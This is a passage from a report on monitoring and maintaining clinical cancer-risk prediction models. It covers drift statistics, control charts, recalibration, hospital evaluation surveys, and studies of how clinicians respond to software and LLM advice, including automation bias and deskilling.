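The index is 0.026. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives the usual interpretation, in which a value below 0.1 is a very slight change and one above 0.2 is significant. (Other users set the upper threshold at 0.25.) By that rule the change is very slight, yet the number of flagged patients and the clinic's work have both doubled.

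The 0.1 rule would also have missed an important change in real data. When the University of Pennsylvania's mortality model began to miss more dying patients in 2020, the share of visits with no recent blood test had risen from 17.7% to 24.1%. That change best explains the problem, but its index is only 0.025, so a hospital relying on the rule would have had no warning from it.

The index can also stay high for so long that it can't help staff choose when to recalibrate the model. Williams and colleagues tested a model that predicts admission from an Australian emergency department, and its index for the patient's presenting complaint was above the alarm threshold of 0.25 in 23 of 24 quarters. Over those six years, the model ranked patients slightly better than it had in training, with an AUROC of 0.875 compared with 0.860. But its calibration got worse, as the average gap between predicted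 and observed rates rose from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points.

du Pisanie and colleagues note that the customary limits are hard to justify statistically. How far the index varies by chance depends on the number of people and bands. With ten equal bands and only 100 patients, a population that had not changed at all would exceed 0.1 about a third of the time. With 10,000 patients it would almost never do so. Significance tests have the opposite weakness in large samples, where they pick up changes too small to matter. A hospital therefore does better to choose limits for each input according to what a change would do to the alerts.

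The index also cannot distinguish a change in patients from a change in measurement, so someone has to investigate. This happened at Clalit, a large Israeli health organisation that used a model to decide which chronically ill patients nurses should contact most often. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that in mid-2023 Clalit's monitoring system detected a shift in one input, a blood test for the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase. The team then simulated the effect of leaving the shift uncorrected. After 18 months, the error would have changed the predicted risk of nearly 10% of patients by more than 0.1 percentage points, and of about 1% by more than 1 percentage point.

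Those errors were small because the test was a minor input. The case is good evidence that input monitoring can catch a real fault, but it doesn't show that the correction prevented harm to any patient. The same fault in haemoglobin results could cause much larger errors in a bowel cancer model.

Checking inputs one at a time can miss a change in how they combine. Williams and colleagues therefore trained a second model to tell the old visits from the new ones. If nothing had changed, its AUROC would have been about 0.5, but it was 0.70. This method is useful for detecting that something has changed, but staff still have to work out which inputs changed and whether the change matters.

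### Control charts

A control chart shows whether this week's figure lies outside the range that chance would normally produce. For a share, such as the share of patients flagged, the usual limits are:

p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the normal share and n is the number of patients that week.

If the made-up clinic scores 1,000 patients a week and normally flags 2% of them, the limits are about 0.7% and 3.3%, or 7 and 33 patients. A doubling to 40 patients is outside the limits, so the chart would probably show it in the first week, even though the change was very slight on the stability index. The Pennsylvania clinics had roughly 10,000 visits a month, which gives limits of about 16.6% and 18.8% for missing blood tests. The true limits would be somewhat wider, because many visits belong to the same patients, but the rise to 24.1% would still have been obvious.

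A stable process falls outside these limits about once in 370 points, so a single weekly chart would give a false alarm about every seven years. A hospital with 50 such charts would have one about every seven weeks.

Slow changes can stay within the limits for a long time. If the number flagged rises from 20 a week to 26, the ordinary chart will take about 15 weeks on average to show it. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is faster because it adds up small excesses:

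new sum = old sum + (this week's count − 20 − 3), or zero if the result is negative.

The 3 allows for ordinary variation. At 26 a week, the sum grows by about 3 each week, so an alarm set at 22 would sound after about eight weeks.

Hospitals can chart a model's accuracy directly when outcomes are known quickly. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a model that predicts blood culture results, which are usually known within days. Over a year that included pandemic restrictions and changing treatment protocols, the model's AUROC averaged 0.78 and no measure went outside its limits. A cancer model's accuracy could not have been charted this way, because most of the year's outcomes would still have been unknown when the year ended.

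### Are there as many cancers as predicted?

Once cancers begin to appear, the simplest check is the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio. A clinic whose model predicted 50 cancers in a year and which finds 60 has an O:E ratio of 1.2, so the model seems to underestimate risk. But the number of cancers varies by chance from year to year, typically by about the square root of the expected number:

z = (O − E) ÷ √E = (60 − 50) ÷ √50 = 1.4.

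By convention, a difference is statistically significant when z is above about 2, so after one year the clinic can't distinguish a 20% error from chance. The 95% confidence interval for the O:E ratio runs from 0.92 to 1.54, so the model could be slightly overestimating risk or predicting about a third too few cancers.

If the pattern continued for a second year, with 120 cancers against an expected 100, z would just reach 2. But even if the true cancer rate is 20% higher than the model predicts, the observed excess will vary by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting an error of that size, the clinic needs about 200 expected cancers, which would take four years. Four similar clinics could reach that number in one year by combining their counts.

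Incomplete outcome data can also distort the ratio. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee tracked a readmission model's O:E ratio every month, using the predictions its record system had stored at the time. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that this may undercount readmissions, because some patients go back to a different hospital. Cancer diagnoses can be undercounted in the same way, and if a clinic lost track of more patients each year, the ratio would fall even if the model stayed accurate.

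### Checking every month without false alarms

Frequent checks catch problems sooner but also produce more false alarms. If a hospital tests a model whose accuracy hasn't dropped on each month's data at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). Staff who investigate several false alarms may stop investigating later alarms.

Some tests allow for this. Dolin and colleagues recommend SAFFRON, a procedure that limits the share of false alarms among all the alarms from a long series of tests, and methods based on e-values. For cancer counts, a simple e-value weighs the possibility that cancers occur 20% more often than predicted against the possibility that the model is right:

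e = 1.2ᴼ × exp(−0.2 × E), where O and E are the observed and expected totals since monitoring began.

The hospital acts when e reaches 20. If the model is right, the chance that e ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. With 60 cancers against an expected 50, e is 2.6. If the excess continued at the same rate, e would be 6.5 after two years and 17 after three, and it would pass 20 early in the fourth. A single test planned from the start for the end of the second year would have just reached significance, so being able to check at any time means detecting this excess later. But it also lets the hospital find a large error quickly. If cancers occurred at twice the predicted rate, e would pass 20 within five months.

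Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to monitor in two steps. Staff first test whether the data have changed. If they have, staff test whether accuracy has fallen by more than a tolerated amount, τ, which they set in advance:

null hypothesis: accuracy before − accuracy now ≤ τ; alternative: accuracy before − accuracy now > τ.

The next step is to look for the groups of patients whose predictions have become worse. The paper proposes this monitoring method but does not report a trial of it, and it leaves several steps as open problems, including what to do when outcomes are scarce. The proposal improves on current practice in one respect, because it requires a hospital to decide, before it sees the results, how much loss of accuracy it will accept.

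The test starts from the assumption that the model is still good enough, which is a weakness when cancers are rare. For example, a health system might have 27 pancreatic cancers in two years, a model whose AUROC used to be 0.80, and a tolerated loss of 0.05. If the true AUROC has dropped to 0.70, the test has only about a one in four chance of detecting the drop, so a result of "no significant loss" would be very weak evidence that the model is still good enough. Hospitals could instead require evidence that the loss is within the tolerated loss, τ, as noninferiority trials do, but with 27 cancers even a perfectly stable model would usually fail.

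A new treatment can make a model's predictions wrong without changing its inputs, so a hospital that checks accuracy only after the input data have changed would miss the loss of accuracy.

### One monitor or one for each hospital?

Pooling data from several hospitals gives more cancers to count, but it can hide a change at one of them. If only one of four equally large hospitals had the shift in risk bands described above, the stability index would be 0.026 at that hospital but only 0.002 for all four together.

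Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, compared one central monitor with a separate monitor for each site. The model they monitored uses MRI scans to predict whether chemotherapy before surgery will eliminate a breast tumour. They took its predictions for 300 patients from four datasets, treated each dataset as a hospital, and inserted artificial changes into the predictions. Each monitor then compared small batches of predictions with a reference set. The researchers scored the monitors by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that were real) and sensitivity (the share of changes detected):

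F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity).

| Monitor | Sensitivity | False alarms, share of unchanged batches | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central monitor | 55% | 7% | 0.671 |
| One per site, compared with the site's first live data | 66% | 20% | 0.685 |
| One per site, compared with all sites' earlier data | 90% | 35% | 0.723 |
| One per site, with a reference that adapts to the site | 82% | 21% | 0.743 |
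| One per site, compared with the site's own earlier data | 86% | 14% | 0.774 |

The separate monitors improved F1 by between 1.4 and 10.3 percentage points, mostly by detecting more changes. They also gave two to five times as many false alarms. F1 doesn't count batches that the monitor correctly did not flag, so it doesn't fully reflect the burden of false alarms on a hospital where most batches are normal.

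The evidence is also thin. The standard deviations across simulations, from 0.15 to 0.37, were all larger than the largest gain, and two of the four "hospitals" had reference sets of only 11 and 14 patients. Rafael-Palou and colleagues did not measure whether the inserted changes made the model less accurate, so a detection counted as a success even if the change did not affect accuracy. The lead author works for Quibim, which sells imaging software. The general conclusion is still plausible, because pooling data from several hospitals dilutes a change at one of them. A group of hospitals should probably monitor inputs and scores at each site but pool their cancer counts.

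### Keeping a fair comparison group

Alerts change what doctors do, which distorts the data a hospital uses to judge the model. Flagged patients have more tests, which find more cancers, so the positive predictive value (PPV) looks higher. An unflagged patient's cancer may go unnoticed for another year, and until then the patient counts as a true negative. Preventive care makes the model look less accurate, because an alert counts as a false positive if the care prevents the predicted event, as in Duke's radiotherapy trial.

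One way to find missed cases is to examine a random sample of patients whom the software did not flag. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that software has reported as normal without their review. This works for X-rays because a radiologist can check each one in minutes and missed abnormalities are not extremely rare. It would work badly for pancreatic cancer because a random sample of 10,000 unflagged adults would include only about two cases a year, and nobody would scan 10,000 people to find them. Linking all patients' records to a cancer registry is cheaper and misses fewer cases, but it is slow.

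Another remedy is to hide a random share of the flags, so that some high-risk patients receive ordinary care. This gives the cleanest comparison, but a hospital would need about 1,100 hidden flags to measure a 3% risk to within one percentage point. A clinic that flags 1,000 patients a year and hides a tenth of the flags would take 11 years to collect that many.

Hiding flags also means withholding a warning from someone who may have cancer. That is hard to defend if a trial has shown that the alerts help patients, but no trial has shown this for most cancer tools. Limited staff time can make a comparison group easier to justify, because some patients would go without the service anyway. In the San Francisco mammogram study, women flagged on days without the fast service became the comparison group. The comparison would have been fair if those days had been chosen at random. A health system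 that can't install a tool everywhere at once can likewise choose at random which clinics get it first.

At a minimum, the hospital should store every score, along with its date, whether anyone saw it, and what the clinician did next. Without that record, nobody can later separate the effect of the model's errors from the effect of the care its scores prompted.

### Repairs, from the smallest to the largest

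Staff should check the data feed for faults before they change the model. If the feed is faulty, the model itself may be sound, and retraining it on faulty data would build the errors into it. After correcting the feed, staff also need to rescore the affected patients, because some of them should have had an alert and didn't.

**Changing the threshold** is the next smallest repair. It suits a model that still ranks patients well but flags too many or too few. The made-up clinic whose flags doubled could raise its threshold until it flagged 2% of patients again. This would restore the original policy if the scores are inflated. But if the patients really are at higher risk, the clinic would be ignoring people it previously thought worth testing, and it needs more appointments instead.

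**Recalibration** corrects the percentages. If 1.5% of patients developed cancer where the model predicted 1.0%, staff can add a constant to every prediction on the log-odds scale:

shift = ln(0.015 ÷ 0.985) − ln(0.010 ÷ 0.990) = −4.185 − (−4.595) = 0.41.

For a patient with a predicted risk of 2%, the log-odds are ln(0.02 ÷ 0.98) = −3.89. Adding 0.41 gives −3.48, which converts back to a risk of 3.0%. A prediction of 20% becomes 27%. Simply multiplying every risk by 1.5 would give almost the same answer for low risks, but it would turn 80% into 120%. (The constant is approximate when patients' risks vary widely, and software can fit it exactly.)

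Re-estimating the constant keeps patients in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. At a 3% threshold, everyone with an old score of about 2% or more now gets a flag. Lowering the threshold to 2% would have flagged the same people, but doctors and patients would still have seen the wrong risk. If the predictions are also too extreme, staff can re-estimate the slope as well as the constant.

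Recalibration works well when the outcome has become more common or less common among all patients. Such a change was one cause of the falling PPV in a national model for American veterans, according to *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*. But recalibration needs enough cancers to give a reliable estimate of the change. The clinic with 60 cancers instead of the predicted 50 should probably wait, because raising everyone's predicted risk by a fifth could make a correct model wrong.

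**Refitting** means estimating the model's weights again from recent patients. It is necessary when the ranking of patients by risk has deteriorated, for example because a new drug has improved the outlook for one type of tumour. Williams and colleagues compared their unchanged admission model with versions refitted every three or six months. Refitting raised the AUROC from 0.875 to about 0.89 and cut the average calibration gap from 4.7 to under 3 percentage points. The two schedules did equally well. An emergency department knows within hours whether it admitted a patient, but if a cancer model needs two years of follow-up, staff can't refit it on this year's patients until two years from now.

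Dolin and colleagues object to letting a model update itself continuously, as some developers would, because it then needs a steady supply of known outcomes, can follow random fluctuations, and has no fixed version to audit after an error. These objections are strong for cancer, where outcomes are few and take a long time to appear. Even an occasional refit produces a new model, which needs its own validation and silent run. In some countries, it may also need a regulator's approval or an update plan approved in advance.

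**Withdrawal** is right when the alerts do more harm than good and no smaller repair will work in time. A hospital should decide beforehand what would trigger it. *Learning Health Systems for Chronic Disease* recommends two or three conditions that automatically prompt a review, such as a sustained decline in calibration, and a standing group to respond. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* adds the milder option of restricting the model to patients or clinics where it still works.

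*Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes a cancer-care model that went through a 77-day silent run, and it sets an unusually specific rule for keeping the model in use. The AUROC must stay within 0.10 of the validated value, both overall and in each demographic or clinical group. A numerical limit is better than none, but this one is generous, since a model's AUROC could fall from 0.80 to 0.70 and the model would remain in use. The rule would also miss a model that doubled every patient's true risk, because the AUROC would not change. A limit on the O:E ratio would catch that error.

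If a fault may be hiding urgent cases, the hospital should suspend the model before looking for the cause or trying these repairs. It also has to tell clinicians that the model is off, because the screen looks the same as when the model is running and has raised no alert for a patient.

### Who checks, and what it costs

Published figures for the cost of monitoring seem scarce. Automatic checks of inputs and scores should be cheap once built, and most of the expense is likely to come from confirming outcomes. If staff spent ten minutes reading the notes of each of 500 flagged patients a year, one model would require about 83 hours of work, and a hospital with 20 models would need roughly one full-time employee. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 paper on radiology software, monitoring often still depends on informal complaints, occasional audits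 and reports of harm.

Most American hospitals nevertheless say that they check their models. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, analysed a 2024 survey of hospitals, and *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports matching figures from the same survey. The percentages are for hospitals that use any predictive models, not just those for cancer.

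| Type of check | At least some models | All or most models | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after installation | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The middle column is the most informative, since a hospital that checked only one of its thirty models could be counted in the first. More than two in five hospitals did not report monitoring most of their models after installation. The real figure may be worse. Only 51% of hospitals answered the survey, the respondent was usually the chief information officer, and the survey measured whether a hospital evaluates its models, not how well. Some hospitals might have counted a single AUROC from the vendor's test data as an evaluation.

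Nong and colleagues (2025) used the 2023 survey and found that 65% of hospitals had predictive models, of which 61% had evaluated them for accuracy, as MedTech Dive reported. ONC's analysis of the same data found that 63% of hospitals had checked all or most of their models, which suggests that the 61% is based on a similarly strict definition. Both figures should be compared with the 71% in 2024, which gives a rise of eight to ten points in a year. Comparing the 61% with ONC's 82% would exaggerate the progress.

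These seem to be the latest national figures on evaluation, and the number of tools to monitor has grown since. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025. The kind of statistical monitoring that Dolin and colleagues propose does not yet cover these tools.

The hospitals that check their models least are probably the least able to do so. Evaluation was more common in hospitals that had built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger system, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Nong's team suggested that other hospitals may lack the money or technical staff, underestimate the possible harm, or believe that evaluation isn't required. A small rural hospital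 would also see too few cancers to learn much about a model's accuracy from its own data. The vendor of its record system could combine counts from hundreds of hospitals, and 80% of hospitals with predictive models used at least one from their record-system vendor in 2024. But Epic's sepsis score is a reason not to leave the checking to the vendor alone, because the hospitals' own researchers found how many cases it missed.

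## How do clinicians respond to the recommendations?

GPs often do not follow recommendations from cancer software, sometimes for good reasons. Most of the evidence for this comes from real cancer tools. In experiments, doctors have also followed incorrect software advice, but almost all of this evidence comes from other tasks, such as answering dermatology questions or diagnosing scans, so it may not apply to cancer risk models.

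### Why GPs leave the tools unused

*Why aren't they used?* (Derksen, Le Noury and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 studies of cancer decision support in primary care, 14 on tools for patients with symptoms and 15 on screening tools, and counted how many reported each obstacle to using the tools.

| Obstacle | Symptom tools (14 studies) | Screening tools (15 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor fit with the practice's workflow | 9 | 4 |
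| Anxiety, scepticism or other negative feelings | 8 | 4 |
| Need for more knowledge or skill | 7 | 2 |
| Interference with the doctor's own reasoning | 6 | 2 |
| Worry about legal liability | 4 | 0 |
| Harm to the relationship with the patient | 2 | 6 |

The table counts the studies in which someone raised each obstacle, so it doesn't show how many doctors agreed or how much each obstacle reduces use. It also can't separate the effect of the type of tool from that of the country, because 13 of the 15 screening studies were American and most of the symptom studies were British. The liability result is the hardest to explain by country, since American doctors presumably have at least as much reason to fear a lawsuit. One GP worried about what would happen if patients learned that the practice had a list of their risks and had not acted on it. The obstacles were much the same in 70 studies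 of tools for other diseases, so most of them are not specific to cancer.

Burns and colleagues interviewed 18 GPs who had used eRATs in the ERICA trial, whose results on cancer stage have yet to appear. The GPs liked having extra "armour" against missing a cancer but said that it made consultations more complicated. One described needing "three heads" to consider the computer's output, the patient's view and the doctor's own. Some felt that the pop-ups distracted them from the patient's reason for coming and undermined their clinical judgement. They disagreed about whether to tell patients their percentage risk. Some felt an ethical duty to share it, but more felt that such numbers were unsuitable for patients, who might misunderstand them and become anxious.

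The GPs regarded an alert as noise if they had already dealt with the problem or thought something other than cancer explained the symptoms better. Ignoring an alert because of another explanation may well be right, since the eRAT percentage is an average over patients with and without one. But there is little evidence on how far another diagnosis should lower the risk, so the GP has to guess. The GPs also said they mostly code symptoms they already consider important, and one said doctors don't regularly code diarrhoea. An alert based on coded symptoms will therefore often reach a doctor who is already thinking about cancer.

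Burns and colleagues invited 70 GPs but could interview only those who used the tool. Doctors who had stopped using it, or never started, may have had stronger objections.

Clinicians often complain about the time alerts take. Fletcher and colleagues studied 60 GPs in 13 practices and found that consultations with an eRAT alert lasted 3.96 minutes longer than others (95% confidence interval 3.45 to 4.47), after adjusting for factors such as the time of day and whether the consultation was by phone. That is a large addition to a 10-minute appointment, but the alert may not have caused all of it. Patients with worrying symptoms trigger alerts and would need longer consultations anyway, and the study had no comparison practices without the tool.

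Half-day sessions with an alert were 5.9 minutes longer than those without, with an interval from −1.5 to 13.4 minutes. Fletcher and colleagues conclude that the alerts did not add to GPs' overall workload, but an extra four minutes is well within that interval, and GPs did not seem to make up the time by shortening later consultations. A better reason not to worry about workload is that alerts were uncommon, appearing in no more than 17% of sessions in 11 of the 13 practices.

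### A tool that GPs liked and rarely needed

Future Health Today, the Australian software whose blood-test module made no clear difference to follow-up, also has a module for unintended weight loss. This module searches coded reasons for visits, diagnoses and prescriptions, estimates the patient's cancer risk and suggests tests. In *Evaluating a Clinical Decision Support Tool for Cancer Risk Assessment*, Martinez-Gutierrez, Chima and colleagues (2025) tested the module with ten GPs in 20 simulated consultations with actors as patients.

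The GPs found the module clear and unobtrusive, and mostly followed its recommendations. Yet most thought it would help other doctors more than themselves. Half either felt they had to follow it or, when the researchers raised the subject, questioned the legal and ethical consequences of ignoring it.

The ten clinicians still declined some suggestions. None ordered CA-125, a blood test for ovarian cancer, but only three saw a female patient. Four rejected a stool test for hidden blood and preferred more direct tests such as colonoscopy. Whether that was a mistake is debatable. Australian guidelines recommend the stool test for some patients with symptoms, and recent research suggests it can help rule out bowel cancer, but a colonoscopy lets doctors look for the cancer directly.

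*Piloting a Clinical Decision Support System for Unintended Weight Loss* (2026) describes how the Melbourne researchers then tried the module in five real practices. Doctors in two of the practices refused to have any pop-ups because they feared alert fatigue, in which people stop noticing alerts that appear too often. They would have seen few, since the module found an average of 13 patients per practice with weight loss recorded in the previous six months, out of about 17,600 active patients. Their objection was probably to pop-ups in general. In three practices, the clinical staff who reviewed the flagged patients worked from lists that a manager or researcher had prepared, rather than using the software themselves.

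### Was the override wrong?

Few studies seem to report how often clinicians override cancer alerts. The closest equivalent comes from the weight-loss pilot, where staff reviewed 60 flagged patients and called back only five, an override rate of 92%.

| Reason for not calling the patient back | Patients |
|---|---|
| The patient was trying to lose weight | 16 |
| The cause of the weight loss was known | 16 |
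| No weight loss, or a data error | 7 |
| Doctors were already investigating | 7 |
| No reason given | 9 |

Most of these decisions look sound, though the nine without a reason are harder to judge. The researchers read the records and classed 24 of the 60 patients as losing weight on purpose, which doctors had usually recorded only in free text that the software could not read. Of the 36 patients with unintended weight loss, 34 received follow-up within six months, although the practices had called back only five.

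Two clinics can override alerts at the same rate but differ in how well they choose which ones to override. Suppose each clinic receives alerts for 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have cancer, and overrides 900 of the alerts. If doctors chose at random, they would override the alerts for about 18 of the patients with cancer. At one clinic, follow-up finds that doctors overrode the alerts for three patients with cancer, so they are good at choosing whom to investigate. At the other, the figure is 18, so the doctors did no better than chance.

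Even in the clinic with 18 missed cancers, 98% of the patients whose doctors overrode the recommendation do not have cancer, so nearly every override looks right if judged by outcome alone. An override can also be right for a patient who does have cancer, for example if a colonoscopy is already booked. Reviewers therefore have to judge a sample of decisions by what the doctor knew at the time.

The override rate also depends on whether a clinic counts alerts or patients. The same eRAT alert can appear several times for one patient. If a GP sees it five times and refers the patient once, the override rate is 80% counted by alert and zero counted by patient.

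Wrongly ignored advice is easier to identify in experiments, where researchers know the right answer. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors may have ignored good answers or asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did.

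### Following bad advice

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system, can lead to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice from the software, such as giving a patient the wrong diagnosis. An error of omission is failing to act because the software raised no alert, such as not investigating a patient's weight loss.

A 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues produced some of the largest errors of commission. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

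| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a similar test of doctors with optional access to ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician reports that 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six fictitious patients. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious errors deliberately inserted. About 70% of the doctors consulted the model, and despite their training, those in the group with flawed suggestions scored significantly lower.

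Both experiments compare bad advice with good advice, so they don't show how the doctors would have done without advice. Part of the difference between the groups may be due to good advice helping one group, not bad advice harming the other. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that partly addresses this problem. In that study, wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to significantly below the professionals' unaided level.

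In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied a model's own errors. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw the model's answers with cited sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

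Doctors ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. In the 171 cases where the doctor was initially wrong and the model was right, the doctor's final answer was still wrong 61 times. In the 48 cases where the doctor was initially right and the model was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer 17 times. The model was right on about 88% of the 192 questions that three doctors rated, so doctors who simply copied it would probably have scored slightly higher than these doctors did. Copying would still be a poor policy in a clinic, because one wrong answer about a melanoma can matter more than several right answers about eczema.

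### Do explanations help?

Explanations can persuade doctors to accept good advice, but they don't reliably help them reject bad advice. Chanda and colleagues asked doctors whether each cited source supported the model's answer.

| | At least one source seemed to support the model's answer | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
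| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The bottom row suggests that a convincing citation makes doctors much more likely to accept a wrong answer. But it includes only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not randomly assign the citations. Doctors who already found the wrong answer persuasive may have judged the source more generously, even though they were told to judge the two separately. Randomly assigning doctors to see the same wrong answers with or without citations would show whether the citations cause the difference.

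Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomised the explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with CT or MRI images. One group worked alone, and the others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The last column shows how often radiologists gave the model's diagnosis when that diagnosis was wrong, with a range where the figure differed between correct and incorrect explanations.

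| Format | Model's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy, percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, with reasons | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

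In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed the model's wrong diagnoses about as often when it gave step-by-step reasoning as when it gave almost no explanation. This gives little support to the researchers' conclusion that such reasoning helps doctors notice the model's errors. Part of the gain from step-by-step reasoning probably came from better advice, because the model was right more often when it reasoned this way. Among cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage.

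The list of five diagnoses did worst, which is surprising because doctors are trained to consider alternatives. But the model was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and they were not the same cases each time, so some of the difference may be due to how believable the mistakes were.

More reasoning also failed to help in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, where biased output removed much of the benefit that less experienced doctors gained from a model. Doctors may also not read an explanation at all. The Australian weight-loss module showed its reasons when the user moved the cursor over the text, but most GPs in the simulation did not view every feature.

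### Experience, time pressure and low PPV

Experienced doctors seem to resist bad advice better but gain less from good advice. In the mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists lost less accuracy when the suggestion was wrong, though they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. In the study of rare blood diseases, the model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. In the Australian simulation, younger GPs spent longer on the recommendations, while more experienced ones were more willing to discuss them with the patient. The largest benefits and the largest errors might therefore both occur among junior doctors.

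None of these experiments seems to have varied how much time doctors had. Time pressure could increase either failure, since dismissing or accepting an alert is quicker than checking it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. In the weight-loss pilot, nurses had time set aside during working hours to review flagged patients, but a GP had to review them in the evening.

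Low PPV probably makes over-reliance on cancer alerts less likely than the experiments suggest. The radiologists in the mammography study began with ten correct suggestions in a row, whereas a GP who investigates the first ten patients with a 2% risk has an 82% chance of finding no cancer (0.98¹⁰). After 50 patients, the chance is still 36%. Burns and colleagues note that most patients at NICE's 3% referral threshold do not have cancer, whether or not the GP refers them, so GPs get little feedback about when to trust a tool. Bad advice is also harder to recognise, because one patient's outcome can't show whether a risk estimate was right.

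The absence of an alert, by contrast, builds trust, because patients without one almost never turn out to have cancer. Errors of omission may therefore be the greater danger with cancer risk tools, yet the experiments above mostly tested wrong suggestions, not missing ones. A closer test would use live consultations and give GPs realistic records in which some risk estimates were deliberately too low and some alerts were missing. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of language models have used written cases or structured tasks, in which doctors don't have to gather information from a patient while the software makes suggestions.

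### Do doctors lose skill?

Doctors who get used to software might become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 Polish study of AI that marks possible polyps on colonoscopy video. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study covered 1,443 procedures that 19 endoscopists carried out without AI. They found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the procedures done before their clinics introduced the software and 22.4% of those done afterwards.

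A fall of six percentage points would matter to patients, because adenomas that doctors miss can turn into bowel cancer. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the patients or in the endoscopists' workload could also explain the fall. The comparison can't show whether any loss of skill would last.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The researchers followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI, and recorded how often each found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

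| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced group, the odds ratio after AI compared with before was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A fall as large as the one in the Polish study is therefore unlikely, but the data are still compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The two studies also measured different outcomes, since not every 5 mm polyp is an adenoma.

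The inexperienced group's result is harder to interpret. After adjustment for differences between the endoscopists, their odds of finding a polyp without AI had barely changed (odds ratio 1.03, 0.79 to 1.34), although they had about 17 more months of experience. AI may have slowed their learning, or the measure may be too crude to detect what they learned. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed, and there was no comparison group of trainees who worked without AI throughout. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) associates AI-assisted training with better colonoscopies later, but it covers only six endoscopists, too few to separate the effect of training from differences between individuals.

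Finding polyps on a video is also a different skill from judging a patient's cancer risk. Endoscopists practise finding polyps in every procedure, whereas a GP sees few new cancers and so has less chance to learn to judge risk. A GP who uses a risk tool could lose the habit of asking about weight loss or rectal bleeding without a prompt from the software. One practitioner in the studies that Derksen and colleagues reviewed feared being "de-skilled" in this way, but nobody seems to have tested whether it happens. Researchers could test GPs on similar simulated patients, without the software, before they start using a risk tool and again a few years later.

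## What keeps the decision with the clinician?

Clinicians control a decision only if they can stop the software before it affects the patient, and have enough time and information to know when they should.

In an invented example, a 42-year-old woman's record wrongly lists her mother as having had breast cancer at 41. It was her mother-in-law who had the cancer. A model using this record gives the woman a 24% lifetime risk of the disease, but her real risk is 12%. Her clinic offers a yearly MRI scan to women with a risk of 20% or more. The software could act on the 24% in any of five ways.

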